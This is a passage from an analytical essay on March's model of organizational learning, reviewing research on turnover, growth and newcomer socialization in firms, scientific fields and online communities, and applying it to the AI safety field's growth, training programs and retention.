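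The curve is also too slight to matter in practice, since a correlation of 0.004 corresponds to less than 0.002% of the variation in performance. The evidence therefore supports a plain negative relationship better than an inverted U, though the negative relationship is weak too.

March's model predicts an inverted U only in organizations whose members learn quickly from the code. A study that pools these organizations with ones whose members learn slowly could miss the initial rise. To detect it, researchers would need to measure how quickly each organization's members learn, and the meta-analysis had no such measure.

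### Newcomers in laboratory groups

Experiments can show more clearly whether turnover affects performance, because the researchers decide who leaves. *Organizational Learning and Forgetting* (Rao and Argote, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment in which turnover did less harm to groups with defined roles and procedures than to groups without them.

*The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018) reports a larger experiment at Carnegie Mellon, which put 109 groups of four people to work on an unfamiliar programming tool and varied who could talk to whom. In fully connected groups, every member could message every other member. In centralized groups, three members could communicate only with the fourth.

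Each group practiced for 30 minutes. In 67 of the groups, the researchers then replaced one member, without warning, with someone who had received the same individual training but had never practiced with a group. Next, the groups had 30 minutes to build a program that sorted and filtered news articles, and then a short session to propose new features for it.

The average number of errors in the programs, calculated from the published regression estimates, was as follows:

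| | Same members throughout | One member replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Centralized | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Fully connected groups made more errors when a member had been replaced, while centralized groups made fewer. Fully connected groups also proposed about 1.3 fewer new features after a replacement, and centralized groups proposed about 1.4 more.

The difference between the two kinds of group was statistically significant for both errors and features. The harm to fully connected groups is less certain, because an increase of 0.7 errors could easily be due to chance. Communication structure and turnover together explained only about 6 percent of the variation in errors, so the number of errors a group made depended mostly on other things.

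Argote and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in transactive memory, a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. Fully connected groups with stable membership had the strongest transactive memory, scoring 55.1 on a questionnaire, compared with 52.4 for those with a newcomer. Centralized groups scored 50.9 without turnover and 52.9 with it.

A newcomer to a fully connected group has to work out an informal division of labor that the others developed during practice. In a centralized group, the division of labor is obvious because everything goes through one person. Members of centralized groups also sent newcomers a larger share of their messages. When the established members of one centralized group were stuck on part of the task, they asked the newcomer, who solved it. In one fully connected group, two established members speculated that the newcomer was doing something random,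 apparently without asking the newcomer.

Similarly, hierarchies coped better with high turnover than teams did in Carley's simulation in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover*. March's organization also resembles the centralized groups more than the connected ones, because its members influence each other only through the code. But in a real group somebody has to ask newcomers what they know, and nothing in March's model corresponds to ignoring them.

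This experiment gives good evidence that turnover can improve output, but not that it does so because newcomers bring different beliefs. The researchers gave each member specialized information about a different part of the tool. The newcomer received the same information as the departing member, so the group did not gain a new kind of expertise. Newcomers could still have approached the problem differently, as the one who solved the difficult step perhaps did.

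Teaching newcomers seems to have mattered at least as much as learning from them. In groups with turnover, messages to and from the newcomer each predicted a stronger transactive memory, but only messages to the newcomer remained significant when Argote and colleagues included both in the same analysis. This is closer to socialization than to newcomers correcting a false code, although the finding concerns how well members knew each other's expertise, not how many errors they made.

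Argote and colleagues also review earlier experiments and field studies, including a 2007 study by Lewis and colleagues. It found that groups with one member replaced did worse than both stable groups and groups whose members were all new. Established members of the partly changed groups expected the newcomer to fill the departed member's role and tended to ignore what the newcomer could contribute. If this is common, close-knit teams could learn least from a steady trickle of newcomers, which works so well in Jo's equations.

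The review also cites evidence that turnover can help. Wells and Pelz found in 1966 that it improved the performance of groups of scientists, and other researchers have found benefits mainly in creative work. A newcomer's different beliefs seem more likely to be useful to scientists than to shop staff, but we cannot tell from better performance alone whether such beliefs caused it.

### Arrivals and departures at Motorola

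Joseph, Rhee and Wilson (2023), in *Corporate Hierarchy and Organizational Learning*, applied March's model to the electronics company Motorola. They used 24 years of company directories to measure how many people joined and left the corporate staff and the subunits below it, and patents to measure recombinant innovation (combining existing technologies in new ways).

Departures mattered more than arrivals for recombinant innovation in the subunits, and departures from the corporate staff mattered most. Joseph and colleagues accept that newcomers' ideas may be critical, but conclude that breaking established patterns of behavior mattered more. In further analyses, the effects differed between technical and nontechnical staff, and between internal transfers and outside hires.

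Of these studies, this one comes closest to March's subject, and its result is not quite what one would expect from his explanation. In March's simulation, a departure is useful because it makes room for a newcomer. Removing a member who agrees with the code does not by itself improve the code.

Departures can help even without new hires if the people who leave had been keeping an old belief in place. Suppose ten people influence the code, and seven hold an outdated belief while three hold the correct one. If five of the seven leave, the correct belief has a majority of three to two. Corporate staff are more likely than most employees to have this kind of influence. Someone still has to supply the correct belief, but the organization may already employ people who hold it.

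Joseph and colleagues link the importance of corporate departures to the fact that corporate staff learn from the code more slowly than other employees do and can update it more quickly. This combination is surprising, because turnover did not help in March's short runs with slow-learning members or in Jo's two-period results with a fast-learning code. Rodan's longer runs, in which some turnover helped even slow learners, fit Motorola better, especially since the company's environment changed over 24 years.

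Patents also measure something different from code knowledge in March's model. A new combination of technologies shows that a subunit explored, but the combination may be useless, whereas March's code improves only when it becomes more accurate. Joseph and colleagues partly address this problem by using internal corporate documents to trace changes in the code, which gives direct evidence of change that studies of sales or errors cannot provide. Showing that the organization knew more would also require evidence that the code's new contents were closer to the truth.

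Corporate staff do not leave at random, either. A company that is abandoning an old business may dismiss the managers who ran it and redirect its engineers at the same time. The departures would then come before new combinations of technologies without being their main cause. The laboratory experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who leaves. It found no difference between replacing the central member of a centralized group and replacing anyone else, but the central members had no more experience or authority than the others, so this is only weak evidence against the Motorola result.

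In the Korean firms, the benefit of turnover came from replacement hiring, while at Motorola departures mattered more than arrivals. These findings can be compatible, since a newcomer's idea may be useless until the person who would have rejected it has left. But an organization could seek the benefit of departures alone by moving people out of positions of influence without dismissing them, or the benefit of arrivals alone by hiring without waiting for anyone to leave.

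### Whether low output counts against March

The meta-analysis offers no good evidence that organizations with moderate turnover perform better than those with very little. A critic might say this refutes March's model, because moderate turnover should improve performance if it improves what organizations know.

But March's positive result concerns the organizational code, and he also found that turnover directly reduces what the average member knows. If sales or service depend mostly on the people doing the work, his model predicts that turnover will usually make them worse. We would expect the negative correlation with service quality if new employees serve customers before they have learned the job.

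Turnover also lowers members' knowledge before it raises it. In the fast-socializing organization of fifty, the code is right on 24 of 30 points and all the members agree with it. If turnover rises from zero to 10 percent per period, the average member's knowledge soon falls by about 5 percentage points. By a rough calculation from the model's rules, newcomers then correct the code about once every seven to ten periods, and each correction adds about 3 percentage points. The average member therefore knows less than before for roughly the first 15 to 20 periods. That is more than a year if a period is a month, and four or five years if it is a quarter.

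This defense has limits. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis compare organizations at one moment, and some of those organizations have presumably had high turnover for years. If the long-run benefit were large and common, it should have raised their performance by the time they were studied, but the average correlation between turnover and performance in such studies was slightly negative.

One possible reason is that many of the studies come from shops, restaurants, hospitals and factories. An employee who leaves a restaurant chain after six months may have known a better way to run the kitchen, but head office sets the procedures and doesn't ask employees for ideas. In the model, such a chain has a high socialization rate and a code learning rate close to zero, so its code would not benefit from turnover. A null result in such places is weak evidence about organizations that do learn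 from their newcomers, but it does suggest that turnover doesn't automatically bring the benefit March described.

The performance studies therefore neither refute nor support March's result. Testing it would require measuring the organizational code, because otherwise any disappointing result could be attributed to an unseen improvement in the code.

### What a direct test would measure

A direct test needs questions that the organization must answer now and whose correct answers will become known later. For example, before the results of large trials arrive, a medical department might record which treatments it believes are effective. Once the results are known, researchers could score the department's guidelines to measure code knowledge and each doctor's private answers to measure individual knowledge.

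Researchers would have to question newcomers on their first day, before colleagues had taught them anything, and repeat the questions regularly. The socialization rate would be the speed at which newcomers' answers move toward the organization's guidelines. Without that rate, nobody could tell whether turnover should help the organization under March's model.

To test whether newcomers' variety is responsible, the researchers would also need to trace individual corrections. When a department drops a mistaken guideline, they would check whether a recent arrival already held the correct view and whether the people who changed the guideline heard it from that person. If a long-serving doctor had urged the correction for years and it succeeded only after an opponent left, that would be evidence for the effect of departures. A correction that followed the publication of a trial might have nothing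 to do with turnover, because members of real organizations, unlike those in March's model, can observe reality for themselves.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying arrivals and departures independently. Some groups would only gain a member, some would only lose one, and others would replace one. To test whether varied beliefs help, the experimenters would give some newcomers the same information as the person they replaced, as in the Carnegie Mellon experiment, and give others different information. They would also have to teach newcomers quickly in some groups and slowly in others, because March predicts that turnover helps only those organizations that teach newcomers quickly.

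Such an experiment would be much easier in a changing world than in a stable one. In a stable world, Rodan's best turnover rate raised the share of points that organizations got right by about 3.5 percentage points. With 30 questions that vary independently, researchers would need roughly 45 organizations with turnover and 45 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. With fifty members each, these organizations would need 4,500 people, plus replacements. In Rodan's changing world, the gain was about 21 points, so the same calculation gives only four organizations of each kind. Real groups would vary more than simulated ones, so these numbers are minimums.

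The experiment would also have to run longer. The Carnegie Mellon groups worked for little more than an hour in total. That is enough time for a group to ignore or include a newcomer, but hardly enough for it to establish a false consensus, teach it to new members and later correct it. Rodan's runs lasted 200 periods. If a group needs an hour in each period to teach its beliefs and revise its manual, a run of that length would take each group 200 hours.

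## How growth differs from turnover

March's organization always has fifty members, and newcomers arrive only when somebody leaves. His turnover result therefore doesn't directly apply to a group that takes in new people and keeps the old ones, as research fields and open communities often do. Harrison and Carroll (2021), in *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, simulate hiring, socialization and departures in organizations that can also grow, and find that these flows of people are central to shaping culture. But they study how organizations transmit a culture, not whether its beliefs are true. The calculations below that connect growth to March's result come from neither work.

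### The newcomer share

Suppose that a group of 100 loses ten members in a period and hires enough people to finish at 125. Ninety of the original members are still there, so 35 of the 125 are new, or 28 percent. If a fraction d of the members leaves and the group's size grows by a fraction g, the newcomer share is

s = (g + d) / (1 + g).

The newcomer share s equals the turnover rate if the group doesn't grow, and g / (1 + g) if it grows at rate g and nobody leaves. A group that grows by 11 percent and loses nobody therefore has about the same newcomer share as one with 10 percent turnover and no growth.

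The unsocialized share U then follows as it did for fixed membership, with s in place of p3. If growth and departures continue at the same rates for long enough, it settles at

U = s / (s + p1 − s·p1).

| Growth per period | Departures per period | Newcomer share | U if p1 = 0.9 | U if p1 = 0.5 | U if p1 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 18% | 53% |
| 11% | 0 | 10% | 11% | 18% | 52% |
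| 25% | 0 | 20% | 22% | 33% | 71% |
| 25% | 10% | 28% | 30% | 44% | 80% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% | 53% | 67% | 91% |

By this measure, growth can have the same effect as turnover. A group that teaches its beliefs quickly and grows by 11 percent per period has the same proportion of unconverted members as March's organization with 10 percent turnover. As with turnover, the rate means little until we know how long a period is, because growth of 25 percent a year is less than 2 percent a month.

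Unlike turnover, growth at a constant rate cannot go on indefinitely. A group of fifty that grows by 11 percent per period has about 400 members after 20 periods and more than 9,000 after 50. After 200 periods, the length of Rodan's runs, it would have 58 billion. Growth therefore has no counterpart to the best long-run turnover rates that Rodan and Jo found. If the group adds a constant five or six people per period, the share of newcomers falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent within 20 periods, and the group gradually loses the variety that growth was supplying.

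### Growth keeps the people who know most

If newcomers make up the same share of the group each period, growth and turnover produce the same mix of long-serving and recent members. After 20 periods, founders make up about 12 percent of the group in both cases. Turnover leaves six founders in a group of fifty, while growth keeps all fifty founders in a group of about 400.

The difference matters most for knowledge that few people have. Under turnover, a tacit skill can die out because its holders leave before teaching enough people. A growing group that loses nobody cannot lose the skill in this way, but the share of members who have it can still fall. If membership grows by 25 percent per period and the number of holders by 10 percent, that share halves about every five periods.

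Growth also keeps people whose departure might have helped. This does no harm in March's model, where members who agree with the code don't affect whether it changes. In real organizations such members often do have influence, and at Motorola departures mattered more for innovation than arrivals did. Growth therefore seems less likely than turnover to lose what a group already knows, but also less likely to correct a mistaken belief that established members defend.

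### Fewer people to teach each newcomer

March keeps the socialization rate p1 fixed however many newcomers arrive. Real newcomers learn largely from other people, and when the newcomer share s is high, each has fewer established members to learn from. There are nine established members per newcomer when s is 10 percent, but only about two and a half when s is 28 percent. Many of the established members are themselves recent arrivals. When s is 10 percent, 59 percent of members have served at least five periods, compared with 19 percent when s is 28 percent.

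As a pessimistic case, suppose p1 falls in proportion to the number of established members per newcomer. A group with a p1 of 0.9 when newcomers make up 10 percent of members would have a p1 of about 0.26 when they make up 28 percent. Its unsocialized share would be 60 percent instead of the 30 percent in the table, and a newcomer would need about eight periods, instead of one, to adopt nine-tenths of the code's beliefs that differ from their own.

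The fall should be smaller where newcomers learn from a handbook, since any number of people can read the same one, but it could easily be this large where they learn by apprenticeship. An organization that replaced 28 percent of its members every period would have the same problem, but growth can produce such a high share of newcomers even when few people leave.

In March's model, slower socialization is often an advantage because it preserves variety. But a fast-growing group has slower socialization and many newcomers at the same time. This resembles the combination of slow learning and rapid turnover, which March found leads to too little exploitation.

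### A larger group changes how the code learns

Under March's rule, the code is more likely to change when the net majority against it in the superior group is larger. If an organization grows from 50 to 250 members and opinion in the superior group stays divided in the same proportions, a net majority of one becomes a net majority of five. With p2 still at 0.5, the code's chance of changing rises from 50 to 97 percent.

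March noted this dependence on size but did not vary the number of members in his simulations. He nevertheless describes the qualitative results in his main text as insensitive to that number. Rodan's comparison of 30 and 50 members offers some support for this, but the range is too narrow to draw conclusions about a group that grows tenfold.

March found that faster code learning lowers final knowledge when members also learn fast. It can also make newcomers less necessary. In Jo's model, which has one member and one belief, zero turnover is best over two periods at every socialization rate if the code copies a correct member with probability above about 0.67. At p2 = 0.5, a net majority of two is enough to exceed that probability under March's rule. The models differ too much for the threshold to apply exactly to March's, but a large group whose best-informed members agree probably needs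 newcomers less than a small one does.

A large group can have the opposite problem if its best-informed members disagree. Consider again the fast-socializing group whose code is right on 24 of 30 points, with a newcomer share of 10 percent. After one round, 4 percent of newcomers outscore the code, usually because they hold one correct belief that it lacks. A group of fifty rarely has more than one such newcomer at a time, and that person alone makes up the superior group. A group of 400 often has two or three. If there are two and they are right about different points, each shares the code's error on the other's point, so both votes tie and the code keeps both errors.

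If only the latest arrivals are counted, a majority of the superior group favors some correction in about 17 percent of periods when the organization has 50 members and 44 percent when it has 400. With 4,000 members the figure is below 1 percent, because about sixteen superior newcomers arrive at once and hardly ever agree on which error to correct. This disagreement blocks corrections because March's rule counts agreement with the code as a vote against changing it. An organization that considered proposed corrections one at a time would avoid the problem, as long as it had time to consider them all.

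### How a research field differs from an organization

A research field's accepted beliefs are spread over textbooks, journals and habits of argument, and nobody has the authority to revise them all, so the field has no single code. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) describes how established scholars pass on their view of a field through reading lists, syllabi and course sequences, and how promotion decisions help enforce the field's boundaries. This is recognizably socialization in March's sense, but different teachers can assign different reading lists.

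People join a field by starting to work on its problems and leave by turning to something else. Funders, universities and journals influence how many do so, but none of them controls the share of newcomers the way a manager can by deciding to replace 10 percent of the staff. Many newcomers are experienced researchers from other fields, so their beliefs are neither random nor untested.

Most fields also contain several schools. A newcomer who adopts everything one school teaches may still disagree with the others, so fast socialization within schools can leave plenty of variety in the field as a whole. The division into schools also means that growth figures for a whole field can mislead. Suppose a field has four schools of fifty people, loses nobody and grows by 11 percent. If the 22 newcomers spread out evenly, each school has a newcomer share of about 10 percent. If they all join the same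 school, its share is 31 percent and the other three schools get no newcomers.

Finally, researchers can test some of their beliefs against reality, which nobody in March's model can do. But no program scores their beliefs to identify who knows best, as the simulation does in the model, so fields rely on signs such as citations, grants and reputation. People can keep ranking high on these measures after better ideas than theirs become available. Economists have studied what happens when such people are suddenly gone.

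### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tests this idea with data on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. An algorithm that matches articles by content, without using citations or coauthorship, identified 3,076 narrow subfields around these scientists' recent papers. The average subfield had about 76 articles by the year of the death. The researchers compared these subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

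After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 percent less in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Total output rose by about 5 percent, too little to distinguish reliably from no change.

The additional articles were unusually influential. Non-collaborators published about 38 percent more articles that became among the most-cited 1 percent, but their output of articles in the less-cited half did not increase. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield. They took up its central questions, but cited more recent work and relied less on the dead scientist's papers.

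The scientists had rarely kept these people out by formal means. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on panels that reviewed grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading scientist was enough to deter outsiders. Output by non-collaborators rose by 13 percent after the deaths of the more highly cited scientists, compared with 4 percent after the deaths of the less cited.

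Collaborators could apparently still discourage entry. In the subfields of the most-cited scientists, output by non-collaborators rose by 14 percent where few or no collaborators had sat on NIH panels, but did not rise where more had. It rose by 22 percent where a subfield's articles were loosely related and by 7 percent where they were closely related. This second difference could be due to chance, though two other measures also showed a larger rise in less close-knit subfields.

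In March's model, a newcomer fills every vacancy automatically and would be just as useful if nobody had left. In these subfields, however, a single departure changed who chose to come and which ideas they brought. This evidence is about departure, but it implies that a field that grows while its leading figures stay may attract many newcomers without attracting the ones who would challenge it.

The study covers an elite of about 5 percent of life scientists, so it is weak evidence about the ordinary departures that make up most turnover. The effect was largest where the scientist's own line of work had been losing momentum, and losing someone at their peak might do more harm than good. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the new entrants did not publish more overall, so other subfields lost some of the entrants' work. Citations measure influence rather than the accuracy that March's model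 is about.

The paper does not recommend pushing eminent people out. It suggests that gatekeeping may benefit a new field by letting researchers build on shared assumptions and methods. The prospect of shaping a field may also encourage people to take the risk of starting one.

### When a field gets larger

The best evidence on the size of scientific fields comes from counts of papers rather than people. Chu and Evans analyzed about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, along with 1.8 billion citations. They asked whether the set of most-cited papers in a subject changes faster or slower when researchers publish more papers in it.

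The most-cited papers change more slowly in larger subjects. One measure is the correlation between the ranking of a subject's fifty most-cited papers in one year and their ranking in the next, where 1 means no change. The predicted correlation is 0.25 for a subject that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000. In the largest subjects, papers in the top 1 percent by citations receive, on average, as many citations as they did the year before, while those just below receive about 17 percent fewer.

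New papers are also less likely to displace earlier work in larger fields. Chu and Evans count a paper as disruptive if later work tends to cite it without citing the papers it built on. The predicted share of disruptive papers falls from 49 percent in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 27 percent at 10,000 and 13 percent at 100,000.

"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" proposes two explanations for the slowdown. Overloaded readers may interpret new papers by relating them to famous ones, which puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. New ideas may also arrive so fast that they compete for attention and none spreads through the field. The second explanation resembles a problem with March's voting rule, in which newcomers who are more accurate than the code prevent one another from changing it because their corrections differ.

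Older fields also tend to be larger, so age could explain part of the pattern. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, compared years within the same subject and controlled for the passage of time. A tenfold increase in papers then raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging did. Size therefore still seems to matter, but a hundredfold increase would raise the correlation by only 0.18, little more than a third of the difference between 0.25 and 0.74.

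Established researchers change how they cite as their field grows, so newcomers who have read only the classics do not fully explain the pattern. The evidence, in the supplement, comes from electrical and electronic engineering, the largest subject in the data. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about 2 percentage points more likely to go to one of the top 0.1 percent of papers. The size of the field when an author first published made much less difference. Fixing the training of newcomers would therefore not be enough to remove the pattern.

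These findings concern growth only indirectly, because a field that publishes a steady 100,000 papers a year is large but not growing. They are more relevant to how a code learns in a large group than to the share of newcomers. A stable list of famous papers also doesn't prove that a field has stopped learning. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, a 1976 paper on a way to measure protein, has ranked first since 1982, yet Chu and Evans acknowledge that one could hardly call the field stagnant.

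### When an online community doubles in a month

Growth in membership is easier to observe online. On Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, regulars complained every September about new university students who did not know the customs. In 1994 the internet provider America Online connected its customers to Usenet, and newcomers then arrived continuously, a change people called the Eternal September.

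The unsocialized share helps explain why a constant stream is harder to absorb than an annual surge. Suppose a fully socialized group with a socialization rate of 0.5 doubles once. Half its members are unsocialized at first, but only about 6 percent still are three periods later. If the group instead doubles every period, the unsocialized share settles at 67 percent.

NoSleep, a later community, coped much better. It is a Reddit forum for original horror stories, where commenters must behave as if every story were true. Even complimenting the author's writing breaks the rules. The forum took four years to reach about 240,000 subscribers. In May 2014, Reddit began subscribing every new user to it automatically, and its membership doubled in less than a month. *Surviving an “Eternal September”*, a post by the Community Data Science Collective, reports over two million subscribers within a year.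 Even if nobody had left, about 88 percent of subscribers would then have been new, though the share among active participants was probably lower.

For *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) interviewed twelve of NoSleep's readers, writers and moderators about how it coped. The interviewees said the community had grown without getting much worse. They credited about a dozen well-organized moderators, who recruited more moderators as the surge approached and used a private forum to agree on how to apply the rules. Ordinary members hid comments that broke the rules by voting them down. Software flagged obvious violations, reminded people of the rules as they wrote, and limited each writer to one story a day.

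NoSleep shows that a community can grow very quickly without socialization breaking down. A dozen moderators could not have taught hundreds of thousands of people individually, but members and software did much of the teaching. The socialization rate therefore depends on both how a group teaches and how many experienced people it has per newcomer.

But NoSleep kept its norms partly by making them stricter. After the surge it explicitly banned stories about supernatural creatures such as demons and vampires, which annoyed established writers who thought they could make such stories believable. A moderator said the tighter rules sometimes left members less freedom, and one writer had begun to contribute less. In March's terms, this is fast socialization into a code that learns little from newcomers. That suits a forum whose main rule is a convention, neither true nor false, but a research community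 that did the same could preserve its mistakes.

The evidence for NoSleep's success is also limited. Kiene and colleagues could recruit only one self-described former member, so they may have missed people the surge drove away. They offer their explanations as propositions for others to test.

Other work on online communities suggests that both the stability and the stricter rules are fairly common. *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), an analysis of a fast-growing Reddit forum, cites findings by Lin and colleagues that communities can keep their quality and character after an influx, and by Chan and colleagues that sudden growth disrupts large communities less than small ones. In interviews for *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022), Reddit users said that small, like-minded groups can rely on shared norms, but that rules and moderation become stricter as a group grows.

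Kiene and colleagues warn that strict rules that prevent a short-term disaster during a surge may also be hard to change once growth slows. They point to research on Wikipedia that links stronger enforcement of norms to fewer newcomers staying.

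## How people enter, learn and leave in the AI safety field

Applying March's model to AI safety would require figures for how many people join the field each year, how many leave, how quickly newcomers adopt its accepted views, and how reliably the field recognizes who is right. Training programs publish a good deal about whom they admit, but much less information is available about departures and newcomers' beliefs.

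### How many people work on AI safety

The latest broad count is probably Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It estimates that the equivalent of 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

McAleese listed organizations and guessed the size of each one's safety staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. This method can miss people who work on safety only some of the time. One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen as overlooked groups were discovered, and suggested that the true current number might be 50 to 100 percent higher.

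The growth rate is even less certain. McAleese fitted growth of 21 percent a year for technical staff and about 30 percent for the rest. But the fit assumes that every organization has had its present number of staff since it was founded, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers count from 2010. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower than it was. The rise from 400 to 1,100 between the two counts, three years apart, is 40 percent a year, but this overstates growth because the later count includes organizations that the earlier one left out.

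Growth has also been uneven across research areas, so a newcomer share for the whole field would hide differences between them. In McAleese's list, organizations that started in 2023 or later account for all 100 positions in evaluations (testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior) and 65 of the 122 in interpretability (studying how models work internally). Agent foundations, a more mathematical approach, lost ten positions when one institute's technical team closed in 2024, and has eight left.

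### Whom the training programs admit

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of its admissions data, *MATS fellow selection* (2026). MATS had received 878 applications three cohorts earlier.

MATS asks applicants to rank the risks from AI and scores how closely their ranking matches a reference ordering. This comes close to measuring agreement with an organizational code. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, part of the same analysis, reports that mentors listed 15.1 percent of the best-matching fifth of applicants as people they might take, compared with 3.8 percent of the worst-matching fifth.

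Even so, the selection is far from complete. The average score, calculated from the published figures for each fifth of applicants, was about 69 out of 100 for all applicants and 77 for those on mentors' lists. The worst-matching fifth still made up about 9 percent of the people on those lists. Some of the gap between the two averages may also reflect ability, since people who know the field well probably match the reference ordering better and do better research.

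For empirical research, MATS also multiplies an applicant's research-skills score by 0.6 if their experience is distant from the work they are applying to do. Research skills make up half of the total, so an otherwise perfect applicant loses 20 points out of 100. This is sensible if MATS wants people who can start quickly, but it disadvantages the applicants who are most likely to know something the field doesn't.

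ARENA, a five-week course in London on machine learning for safety research, is about as selective. For May 2026, it received 571 applications and made 30 or 35 offers (its report gives both figures). Twenty-seven people started, about the same as in the two previous cohorts. ARENA selects for technical aptitude and for how likely applicants are to pursue AI safety, and advertises mainly where people already know about the subject. Its participants included epidemiologists, neuroscientists and particle physicists, but their beliefs about AI risk may have varied much less than their training.

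BlueDot Impact runs free online courses on a much larger scale. Its *About us* page lists 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022 and 3,500 people trained in 2024, when it also taught governance and biosecurity. BlueDot doesn't select mainly on credentials, but *Is the AGI Strategy course right for you?* directs people who haven't thought seriously about the risks of advanced AI to a two-hour introduction first. The AGI Strategy course doesn't cover algorithmic bias and fairness, so people concerned about those topics are likely to go elsewhere.

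Most course graduates are probably not joining the field as McAleese counts it. BlueDot Impact reports that 25 percent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, which would be 875 people from the 2024 intake. McAleese's growth rates imply that the whole field added only about 220 positions in the year to 2025. Many of the graduates' roles must therefore fall outside McAleese's count, unless the count is badly wrong or the 25 percent doesn't apply to 2024.

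### How many stay

MATS reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This figure doesn't give a yearly departure rate, because the other 25 percent includes both people who left the field and people who never found a job in it.

Suppose the average alumnus finished two years ago. If all alumni entered the field and the departure rate was constant, about 13 percent left each year. If 15 percent never entered, the annual rate for the rest was about 6 percent. Either figure would apply mostly to early-career researchers, who may leave at a different rate from established ones.

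Other data on alumni have the same problem and additional ones. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, the share of respondents who reported working at an AI safety organization ranged from 83 to 100 percent across cohorts. That is higher than MATS's figure for all alumni, perhaps because alumni who had left the field were less likely to answer. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, but only those who had mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and it describes its results as "directional".

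Staff turnover at individual organizations would be a poor measure of turnover in the field, because a researcher who moves from one safety organization to another stays in the field and takes their knowledge along. The institute that closed its agent foundations team in 2024 appears again in McAleese's list that year as an advocacy organization with five staff.

### An illustrative newcomer share

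The growth formula, s = (g + d) / (1 + g), needs only a growth rate and a departure rate. The example below rests on these assumptions:

- The field has 1,100 people at the start of the year. This is McAleese's count and may be too low, but the newcomer share doesn't depend on it.
- It grows by 25 percent in the year, the average of McAleese's two rates weighted by the number of staff.
- Ten percent of the original members leave. This is a guess within the 6 to 13 percent range from the MATS calculation.
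- Everyone who fills a position is new to the field and stays until the end of the year.

The field then loses 110 people, takes in 385 and finishes with 1,375. The newcomer share is 385 / 1,375, or 28 percent. Other assumptions give:

| Growth per year | 5% leave | 10% leave | 15% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 21% | 26% | 30% |
| 25% | 24% | 28% | 32% |
| 40% | 32% | 36% | 39% |

So perhaps a quarter to a third of the field has less than a year's experience in it. The training programs are large enough to supply that many people. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, which would mean 360 places if each were as large as the summer 2026 cohort. ARENA's last three cohorts had 83 participants, and the governance research center GovAI had 74 fellows, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. That makes 517 places in total, although some people attend more than one program and others already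 work in the field, as eight of ARENA's 26 graduates did. Companies and universities also take in people who have attended none of these programs.

### How quickly newcomers take up prevailing views

The programs teach quickly. A BlueDot Impact course takes 25 to 40 hours, sometimes in a single week. ARENA's participants estimated that learning its material on their own would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, nearly twice the length of the course. They worked in a building full of safety researchers, and many said they learned most about the wider field over shared meals.

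MATS relies on something closer to apprenticeship. Its *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, a high ratio that may be hard to maintain. If all the mentors belonged to the field as McAleese counts it, one in eleven people in the field would have been mentoring for MATS that summer.

None of this measures the socialization rate. The nearest figure is from ARENA, whose participants rated their confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them at 7.4 out of 10 before the course and 8.7 after it. They became more committed to the field, but they could still think its main research program is mistaken. MATS could come much closer to measuring the rate by repeating its risk-ranking question at the end of the fellowship. Any movement toward the reference ordering would show how quickly fellows adopt at least that part of the code.

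The missing rate makes a big difference to how much variety newcomers supply. Take the illustrative field above, with 25 percent growth and 10 percent departures a year, and suppose people arrive evenly through the year with none of the prevailing views. In monthly terms the newcomer share is 2.7 percent, and the unsocialized share U settles at these levels:

| Chance per month of adopting a prevailing view | Unsocialized share |
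|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.17 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 0.02 | 58% |

In the second row, newcomers adopt nine-tenths of the prevailing views within a year. If the true rate is closer to the one in the first row, only 5 percent of people in the field would not yet have adopted its view on a given question, even with 28 percent of them new. Selecting applicants who already agree with the field would lower all four figures, because they have fewer views left to adopt.

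### How well researchers recognize good work

Unlike March's program, safety researchers have to judge for themselves who is better informed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how far researchers agree when they judge research proposals. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience scored them, with four researchers per question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

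Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals on the same question matched the preferences of the other pair only 53 percent of the time, when chance would give about 50. After discussion, preferences matched 49 percent of the time overall. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68 percent, only when the researcher still felt strongly confident after discussion, as they did for fewer than one in five preferences.

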